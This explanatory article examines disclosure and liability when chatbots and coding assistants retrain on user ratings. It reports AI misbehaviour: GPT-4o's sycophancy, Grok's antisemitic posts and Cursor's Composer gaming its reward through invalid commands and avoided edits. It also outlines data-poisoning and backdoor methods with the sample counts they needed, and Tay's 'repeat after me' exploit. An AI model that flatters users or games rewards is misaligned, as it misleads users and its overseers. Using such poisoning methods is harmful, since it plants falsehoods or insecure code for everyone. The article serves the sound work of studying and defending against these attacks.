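# Disclosure and accountability rules for AI systems that retrain on public interactions

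## How users' conversations change a deployed model

Disclosure and accountability rules for AI systems that retrain on public interactions are the laws, regulators' orders and company commitments that determine what a company must tell people when it trains its models on their interactions, and who is responsible for the damage when what users do makes a model behave badly. These systems are mostly chatbots and coding assistants that run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Many developers, the companies that train and maintain these models, collect what users type and how they rate the answers, and train later versions on it. So a chatbot can behave differently in June than it did in May because of what some of its users did in between. The change also affects deployers, the organisations that use someone else's AI system in their own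 work or service. For example, the chatbot on a clinic's website may start behaving differently even though the clinic changed nothing.

Retraining a language model, in the strict sense, means changing its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next fragment of text is. Most deployed systems leave their weights fixed while they answer, as the financial-data company S&P Global (2026) notes. A model can still seem to learn during a chat because it responds to the text it is given, which includes the conversation so far and anything the surrounding software has looked up and added. The programmer Simon Willison warns people who install a model on their own computer, hoping it will learn from their chats, that this is "probably not going to work". One user's conversation changes the weights behind everyone else's answers only if the developer collects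 it and trains on it.

### Training on conversations and ratings

Periodic retraining is the slow way for users' conversations to change a model. The developer gathers user data over weeks or months, trains the next version on it and releases that version, often under a new name. Grok 4.5, from July 2026, is an example. SpaceXAI and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trained it partly on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that record how programmers and AI agents work on code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The simplest use of such records is imitation, in which training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce similar text.

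A conversation can affect a model years after it takes place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, may keep consenting users' chats in its training pipelines for up to five years in de-identified form, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Withdrawing consent stops future use of the chats, but they stay in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

A feedback signal is a rating, click, edit or acceptance that the developer uses as a training target. A thumbs-up contains no text to imitate, so the developer first has to turn it into a score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed public account from Meta, describes training a chatbot on the heart emojis that users leave on its answers. Only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages get a heart, but the team chose this signal because new users who give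 more hearts are somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later.

The team then assembled a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user gave the answer a heart or 0 if not. Answers with hearts made up 10% of the set, far above their natural share, so that the model would have enough of them to learn from. The team used these examples to train a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate P(heart | conversation, answer), the probability that a user would give the answer a heart.

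The team then trained the chatbot itself. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers, a reward model scored them, and training adjusted the chatbot to favor the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, scored answers to separate sets of prompts. Helpfulness counted for 0.7 and safety for 0.3 in every version, while the team tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version earned 9.7% more hearts than the version with no heart reward, and the 0.3 version earned 28% more. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness and safety scores slipped. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot began closing with "Bye! Sending Love!".

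A few users can affect everyone through the reward model. Users give hearts to very few answers, but the reward model can score any answer to any prompt, so the patterns it learns from those users also affect the answers given to people who never rated anything. Han and colleagues describe the feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They tried filtering out ratings that punished the chatbot for proper refusals, saw little benefit, and left the adversarial examples in the data, relying on the separate safety reward to contain them.

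Users also give feedback in words when they correct a chatbot during a conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted such corrections from real conversations and had a model judge whether each one should apply to every future user with the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should. The rest were closer to personal preferences, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. With the corrections, a strong model fixed the fault in 89% of real cases, compared with 70% without them, though human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated judge behind both figures. Developers therefore have good reason to want this data, but anyone who trains on it has to decide which users' preferences become the default for everyone.

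Developers can use feedback from users to update a model slowly or quickly. OpenAI used it at the slower pace with GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, which had received five major updates in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Updates several times a day

Online learning means updating a model's weights continuously, or many times a day, from live use. It is unusual, and the clearest example is Cursor, which announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had acquired it. Cursor's Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the traffic at over 400 million requests a day and gave a simplified version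 of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training that maximises this reward therefore produces a model that makes a suggestion when acceptance is likely enough and otherwise shows nothing. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

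Developers retrain quickly because the method relies on users' reactions to the current version's behaviour, and clicks collected before the weights change reflect the previous version. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab version and collect the data for the next step.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle: Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could use four versions of Composer in a day.

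Cursor also reported faults that training had introduced. One arose because Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool such as the file reader. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because those attempts carried no penalty. This resulted from how Cursor filtered its training examples, and no user intended it. When behaviour shifts in a deployed model, the cause may therefore be the developer's training process rather than the model's users.

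Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating harder to get away with than training in a simulation does, because real people who want working code will react badly to it. That seems right for those users, but a group that wants a wrong answer will reward the fault, and live training will then reinforce it.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A chatbot can also change overnight without any training. The mildest case is memory, where the software stores facts about one user and adds them to that user's later prompts. This does not affect other users. OpenAI has separate settings for personalization and for training, which it calls model improvement.

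With live retrieval, a chatbot searches the web or a social network before it answers and copies what it finds into the prompt. A group that floods the network with a claim can therefore change the answers within minutes for anyone whose question brings up those posts. The effect can disappear once the posts are gone.

A developer can also change the answers for all users at once by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of every conversation. This takes far less time than replacing a model. When OpenAI had to undo a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the old model on Monday, and that took around 24 hours.

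If a legislature required a notice whenever a developer "retrains" a model, Cursor could have to issue four a day, many about differences no programmer would detect, while OpenAI would not have to issue one for its Sunday-night edit. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives a similar example from hiring. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.) In one variant, an HR department periodically retrains its applicant-screening system on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. In another, the department adjusts the scoring and lowers the shortlist cut-off through an ordinary settings screen, and the risk may shift even though no code or training data has changed.

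A rule that applied to changes in a model's behaviour, rather than its weights, would cover both variants. But it would also apply to a search-connected chatbot every time somebody posted something new online, which no developer could usefully report. A workable rule probably has to specify which routes of change it covers.

Falsehoods in a model's weights also have to be corrected differently. Someone can ask for a false post to be removed, and a user can delete a stored memory, but a falsehood in the weights isn't stored in a single place where it can be erased. The developer has to retrain the model, restore an older version, or cover the fault with an instruction or a filter.

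### Four questions inside "disclosure"

People who call for disclosure may want to know, among other things, whether a developer uses conversations and ratings for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out.

That help article also gives no dates for updates. OpenAI did not announce the 2025 update that made its model more flattering in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

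The developer decides which signals to use in an update, how much weight to give each, and what to filter out. Meta's researchers and Cursor have published a good deal about these choices, in research papers and blog posts that few ordinary users will read.

What the update changed is the hardest of the four things to disclose, because the developer may not know. Cursor reported that after live training of Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These averages would be much the same if the model had also learned one false statement about one person. An update notice (a statement to users, customers or a regulator that a deployed model has changed) can give the date and leave out everything else.

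### One false statement and several hundred accounts

A hypothetical case shows how these questions bear on responsibility. Four hundred accounts agree to get a chatbot to produce a false statement and to rate the answer up each time. They are coordinated users, meaning people or accounts that act together to change what a system says to everyone. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change a model's behaviour. The developer trains on the ratings and releases an update, and the chatbot then repeats the statement to anyone who asks. In version A, the statement is that a local bakery failed a hygiene inspection, and the bakery loses customers. In version B, the statement is that twice the labelled dose of a common painkiller is safe, and a reader who takes that dose is hospitalised.

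The group's 400 hearts would be nearly all the positive ratings on the subject of the bakery, even though they would be only 0.4% of the positive examples in a data set like Meta's, with 100,000 hearts. Few users ask about any one bakery. If ordinary users raised it 2,000 times while the developer was collecting data, and gave hearts at the usual rate of 0.1%, they would leave two.

The attempt may still fail, because in Meta's method the reward can favour the false claim only if it appears among the chatbot's four candidates, and questions about the bakery may never come up in training. The claim could reach the model more directly if the developer also trains on the text of rated conversations. OpenAI says that it may use the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also describes storing the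 whole conversation and possibly training on it. Version B is probably harder to carry out, because a safety reward has some chance of catching a dangerous dose, whereas annotators who look for harmful content have no reason to know a bakery's inspection record.

In both versions, the sentence that reaches the public has no obvious author. Nobody at the developer wrote or approved it, and the accounts never published it to the bakery's customers or to the patient; they only clicked on an answer in a private chat. The developer did choose to train on ratings, and it decided how much they would count and what to test before release. If the same accounts had posted the claim on a site that the chatbot searches, the baker could have found the posts. Instead, the baker can see only that the chatbot began to say something false. The developer's standing statement that it may train on conversations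 was true the whole time, but the baker can't learn from it when or why the sentence appeared.

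## Incidents in which users moved a deployed system

The bakery case requires a group that acts together, a set of ratings, and a developer that retrains on them. The best-known public incidents each lack at least one of these. In 2016, users coordinated to attack Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from them. In 2025, user ratings helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering, but nobody had organised the users who gave them. That same year, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after a change to its instructions, without any retraining. A network of pro-Russian websites looks like a coordinated attempt to change what chatbots tell all users, but researchers disagree about how far it has succeeded.

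### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and wanted it to sound like a good-natured young American. Users set out to make it post abuse and succeeded within hours. One easy method was to type "repeat after me" followed by a message, which Tay then posted. But Tay also worded some of the abuse itself. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began by parroting people and ended up generating racially and politically charged posts.

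The share of Tay's abusive posts that copied users' words matters for deciding who was at fault. If Tay only copied, the users wrote the abuse, and Microsoft's mistake was to let strangers dictate what its account posted. If Tay learned abuse from some users and then produced it for others, the incident was data poisoning, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) classifies it. Microsoft did not say in its apology what share of the posts were copies.

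The evidence that Tay learned anything lasting is also weaker than the usual account suggests. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a class essay from a year later, describes Tay as using people's replies to refine its conversational model. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But the quoted sentence ends by promising an experience "more personalized for you", which sounds more like remembering each user than retraining the model for everyone. A chatbot can also produce new abuse without learning anything, by responding in kind when users fill the conversation with abuse. The posts alone can't show whether Tay learned, though Microsoft's logs probably could.

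Tay was online for 16 hours before Microsoft shut it down. A spokesperson told eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. Lee said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. So Microsoft blamed the users for attacking and itself for being unprepared, and did not treat the first as an excuse for the second. (South Korea had a similar scandal in 2021 with the chatbot Lee Luda, though the regulator there acted over private messages in its training data.)

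### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI used ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to train a new version of GPT-4o, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two slightly different explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including the new feedback reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

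The same user clicks can train a model to prefer frank answers or flattering ones, depending on how much weight the developer gives them. Suppose, in an invented example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the developer multiplies the thumbs reward by 0.4, the frank answer wins by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the developer multiplies it by 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

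OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward flattery, but it never said that the clicks caused the shift. Although the company had full access to its own training data and records, it could not determine how much each change in its update had contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The company tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But one of the measures in such trials is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and a model trained to please the people who click those buttons will tend to score well on it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the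 users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The flattering version was in general use from Friday until about Tuesday, although the Sunday-night edit to the system prompt reduced the flattery. OpenAI did not blame the users, writing, "It's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials go well, and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also admitted that its release notes had said too little and promised that future ones would explain known limitations.

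That last promise would not have helped in April, because OpenAI did not yet know that the new version flattered users. OpenAI could have mentioned the new feedback reward in a notice that Thursday, which would have given readers a reason to watch for changes without telling them which changes to expect.

Cursor's live training of Composer produced a similar but less conspicuous fault in 2026. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made to a programmer's code. Training came to favour asking the programmer a clarifying question over making a risky edit, because Composer could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The programmers had been using Composer for ordinary work, and Cursor attributed the fault to a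 quirk in its reward formula.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok answers people in public on the social network X, where anyone can tag its account under a post. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler, repeating antisemitic tropes and calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had contributed to this partly just by posting on X. In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI, then Grok's developer, said that an update had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

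In its statement, xAI blamed code "upstream" of the bot and called it "independent of the underlying language model". The update had brought old instructions back into use. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see when the behaviour stops. It named three passages, which Willison (2025) quotes. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A model that follows such instructions well is likely to answer a hateful post with something hateful.

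The faulty update was active for 16 hours. It went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, so it would have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day. The fact-checking site PolitiFact records that Grok's account disowned its earlier posts around the same time. xAI froze the account that evening, although people could still talk to Grok in a private tab, as the television station KEYT reported.

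Three explanations of the cause soon circulated. The post from Grok's account cited "an earlier model iteration". The next day Elon Musk, xAI's owner, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", placing much of the blame on users. At the end of the week, xAI blamed the old code and apologised in a statement that is the most detailed of the three explanations and the only one to describe any tests. Grok's explanation is very weak evidence because a chatbot generates accounts of its own workings as it does any other answer, and xAI later contradicted it.

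If xAI's explanation is right, a law requiring notice of retraining would not have covered this episode, just as it would not have covered OpenAI's Sunday-night edit. A law that also covered changes to instructions might still not have produced advance notice, because xAI described the code as deprecated and probably did not mean to bring it back. A developer can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made, but it can report afterwards what went wrong. xAI did so four days later, though no law required it, in enough detail for outsiders to compare its account with what they had seen.

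### Websites that seed chatbots with false stories

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread Russian propaganda in many languages. The network, known as Pravda, published 3.6 million articles that year. Hardly anyone seems to read them, and one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Many researchers have therefore concluded that the articles are meant for machines, and call the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. The articles could reach a chatbot's answers through live retrieval or through training data.

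The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. The word "infected" in the title implies that the network caused this, but the test results don't establish that. According to Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, 56 of the test's 450 answers linked to the network's Pravda sites. At a rate of 33%, about 150 answers repeated false stories, so even if all 56 were among them, more than 90 false answers had no visible link to the network. The chatbots may have picked up those stories elsewhere.

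In NewsGuard's later *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the news in general more than 28% of the time. This makes the earlier figure of one third look less remarkable, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the chatbots and the claims were different.

Researchers in Manchester and Bern repeated the exercise in April 2025 for a peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, and got a much smaller number. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 (8%), and only four of those used the link to back up the falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting some answers that had flagged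 a story as disinformation.

A fairly similar share of answers linked to Pravda sites in both tests, 12% in NewsGuard's and 8% in the later one. Much of the gap between 33% and 5% therefore probably comes from which questions and chatbots each team chose and what it counted as repeating a claim.

The Manchester and Bern researchers think the links instead come from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. They reason that if grooming worked, Pravda links should appear in answers to many kinds of questions. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that hardly anyone but Pravda had covered, and none appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

 

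The test does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because anyone who wanted to plant a story would choose such topics, where no reliable coverage would compete with it. The audit acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose, and the security-law site Lawfare argues that gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding both contribute.

The training-data route is harder to study. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 one year later. All of those together would make up only 0.002% of a single monthly release of about two billion pages. They could still do harm, because 250 documents were enough to compromise a model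 in a laboratory result that DFRLab cites.

It is not clear whether any model has learned from the archived Pravda articles. DFRLab tested an open model from Meta by giving it the first sentence of a known article and checking whether it could write the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to use older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A model will therefore not necessarily learn from a page because it was archived, and DFRLab's prediction that Pravda will "almost certainly" skew future answers has not been confirmed. Some developers are already acting. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, includes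 the network among the sanctioned domains singled out in the model's training data.

Two tests from the summer of 2026 produced results between the earlier figures. In one, the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a different Russian outlet, a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions, and put them to five companies' models in three languages. Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected them in 52%. Most of the remaining answers discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

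NewsGuard worked on the other test with the American broadcaster NPR. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they asked six chatbots 30 questions in English about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. The comparison with search is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot will mostly look the story up some other way.

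The companies mostly objected to the tests. OpenAI pointed out that Demos had used a retired model that was never in the public ChatGPT, and Mistral pointed out that Demos had tested a raw model without the checks in its finished product. Google called NPR's questions "rare" and unrepresentative. After NPR passed on the failed questions, Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for them, but this may not have addressed any others. In the replies that the two outlets quoted, no company accepted responsibility for a particular false answer.

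### An invented wristband and a hot-dog champion

In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed that fake reviews could lead chatbots to recommend a nonexistent product, a fitness wristband called the Apollo 9. At CCTV's request, an industry insider bought software on a shopping site and used it to write reviews by fictional customers and experts, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). The wristband supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). A popular chatbot soon recommended it, and three days later several did. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the insider used little more than ten articles. Because the product was invented, the chatbots' answers were easier to trace to their source.

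A month earlier, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain had done much the same alone. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how 20 minutes of work led both companies' tools to call him a champion hot dog eater. Google later tightened its policy on manipulating AI search, according to ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation*. The change targeted the people who plant such material.

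The speed suggests that the chatbots found these pages by searching, without being retrained, although The Star calls the wristband case data poisoning. Both stunts deliberately filled a data void, which is some evidence that voids and manipulation are not rival explanations. They also resemble the bakery case more than the Russian stories do, because few people write about one bakery's hygiene and a handful of planted pages might be all that a chatbot finds.

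### Tracing a shift to its cause

Incidents like these become public because the output is grotesque or because a journalist or researcher went looking. A false sentence about a bakery in an otherwise sensible answer would probably go unnoticed. Publicized incidents therefore can't be used to work out how often users shift a deployed model, and neither can audits, because auditors choose questions that are likely to cause trouble.

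Finding the cause can be difficult even for the developer. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI received complaints that the model was overfamiliar. It checked for verbal tics and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the rise to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. An outsider might well have suspected a prank in which users rewarded goblin jokes with thumbs-up.

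OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the goblin versions in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked. The habit had spread to answers outside that personality, probably in part because the model's own answers were reused as training examples. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it developed the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. Users had noticed the habit early on, but only OpenAI could examine the reward scores and training outputs that explained it.

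## Experiments on how many users it takes to shift a model

Several teams have run experiments with small models and simulated users, choosing how many false ratings to put in the training data and comparing the result with a model trained without them. A few hundred votes, or even a handful of corrected code samples, can change how a model behaves on a narrow subject. But the effect varies greatly with the training method and how the researchers question the model afterwards.

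### One user with two hundred votes

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT tested whether an ordinary user, who can't write the model's answers or directly edit its training data, could plant a false fact using only prompts and votes. Such a user can word a prompt so that the model sometimes states a falsehood, then vote for that answer when it appears. If the developer trains on those votes, the model may start repeating the falsehood to people who ask a plain question.

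The main test used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and an invented animal called a wag. The team trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, with 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public data set used to represent other users. The model picked the false description of a wag in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% under a stronger version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall quality would not have noticed the attack.

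The team also varied the number of false votes, this time using false financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The original model chose the false headline 34% of the time. One hundred false votes raised that rate by a statistically significant amount, and it was still 73% when they were mixed with 10,000 clean votes. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while the clean votes concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

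Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the danger, because people mostly ask chatbots open questions. When asked "What is a wag?" without any answer options, the model still answered from its earlier training, even after 2,000 false votes out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. After 200 false votes, 60% of the model's answers to open coding tasks contained the security flaw that the attacker had voted for. The model could already write the flawed version, so the votes only had to make it more likely to do so. A made-up hygiene inspection is more like the wag than the code, which suggests that the 400 accounts in the bakery case might struggle if they relied on votes alone.

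The training method matters too. These results come from a technique that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. When the team switched to direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the falsehood appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% seen with the first method.

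The study assumes that the developer trains on every vote. Its "single user" needs no special access, but in these tests that user supplied at least 1% of the votes. In a data set like Meta's, with 100,000 hearts, 1% would be 1,000. The experiments do not show whether 100 votes would still work among a million.

### Nine corrections out of 85,082

An earlier study, *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), looked at coding assistants that learn from users' corrections. The attacker had more control in this study, because they could choose the exact words of a correction for the model to imitate. The team built its own system around an open model with 350 million weights and used public code to simulate five successive rounds of user feedback.

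Nine malicious samples among the 85,082 in the last round were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The triggers were ordinary lines a programmer might well type. One backdoor made the model suggest an outdated and insecure encryption setting in 68.6% of attempts. Another made it suggest installing a malicious library in 28.7%, and an advertisement appeared in 20.5%.

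The effect faded when clean feedback followed. In a second test, the team poisoned the first round at the same rate of 0.01%, and all three backdoors had stopped working by the third round. At a rate of 1%, two of the three still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean rounds. Poisoning the data again revived all of them. Frequent retraining on clean feedback is therefore a partial defence, since a small group would have to keep poisoning the data. Retraining also makes evidence disappear, because by the time the baker complains, the developer may have replaced the version that made the claim with one that doesn't repeat it.

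Sun and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts for every 100,000 users who share their data, if each account gave as much feedback as an average user. Ten accounts would cost $1,000 a year at the price they quote for a GitHub Copilot subscription, $100 a year.

Another attack targeted a system that stores users' corrections and looks them up as examples instead of changing the model's weights. The system accepted 88 of 94 malicious samples, but these changed the answers to between 0.6% and 8.8% of later test queries.

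### A fixed number or a fixed share

The largest experiment on the question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. This is evidence against the estimate of ten accounts per 100,000, which assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data and that a bigger service would therefore be harder to shift. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor they planted made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

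The attack worked at every model size with 250 malicious documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set, where the backdoor made Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The team found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

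Later work mostly agrees. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned samples made models leak their training data about as often in a data set of 10,000 examples as in one of 2,500. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect. However, the planted habit was answering in German, and the clean data were number sequences. The effect vanished when ordinary instructions replaced all of those sequences, so the result may have little bearing on chatbot ratings. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and how far training has progressed, so the figure of 250 should not be treated as a constant.

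The main evidence against a small fixed number comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot through a reward model, as Meta did with hearts. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this method is relatively robust, and that an attacker had to poison at least 5% of the data. Five percent of Meta's million examples would be 50,000, so 400 accounts with one vote each would be far too few. If the result for fine-tuning applied instead, 400 might be more than enough. Nobody outside the company can say which figure is closer, and the answer may differ between a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers in general and a claim about one bakery.

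### The theory of collective action

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a mathematical theory of users who agree to alter their data so that a company's algorithm links a chosen signal to a chosen answer. They had in mind gig workers and others who depend on a platform. The algorithm is a classifier, a program that assigns labels, and the group succeeds when the classifier gives the group's answer to an input that carries the signal.

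Let α be the group's share of the training data. Let u be the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal, and let Δ be the lead, from 0 to 1, that the strongest rival answer has over the group's answer in that data. If the classifier learns perfectly from what it is given, the group's success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × u × Δ.

Suppose the bakery group supplies 400 of a million examples, so α is 0.0004. Suppose also that 20 of the other examples concern the bakery, so u is about 0.00002, and that all 20 contradict the group, so Δ is 1. The fraction (1 − α)/α is 2,499, and the bound is 1 − 2,499 × 0.00002, or about 95%. This is roughly the same as dividing the 20 opposing examples by the group's 400, which gives a failure rate of at most 5%. Adding another million examples about cookery or football would barely affect the bound, because it would change neither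 of those counts.

For the painkiller in version B, ordinary users might well supply 1,000 examples about the right dose. The formula then gives 1 − 1,000/400 = −1.5, so the theory doesn't guarantee the group any success. The group could still succeed, because the formula gives only a minimum. But the formula suggests that a coordinated group has the most power over subjects that few other people mention, which are also the subjects a developer is least likely to test.

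A chatbot is not a classifier, and no real model learns perfectly. The full formula includes a term for the learner's imperfection, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision. The experiment by Souly and colleagues shows why that term matters. If ordinary text never contained the trigger phrase, u would be zero, and the simple formula would predict success for a group of any size. But 100 documents failed, and the models needed somewhere between 100 and 250 to learn the association.

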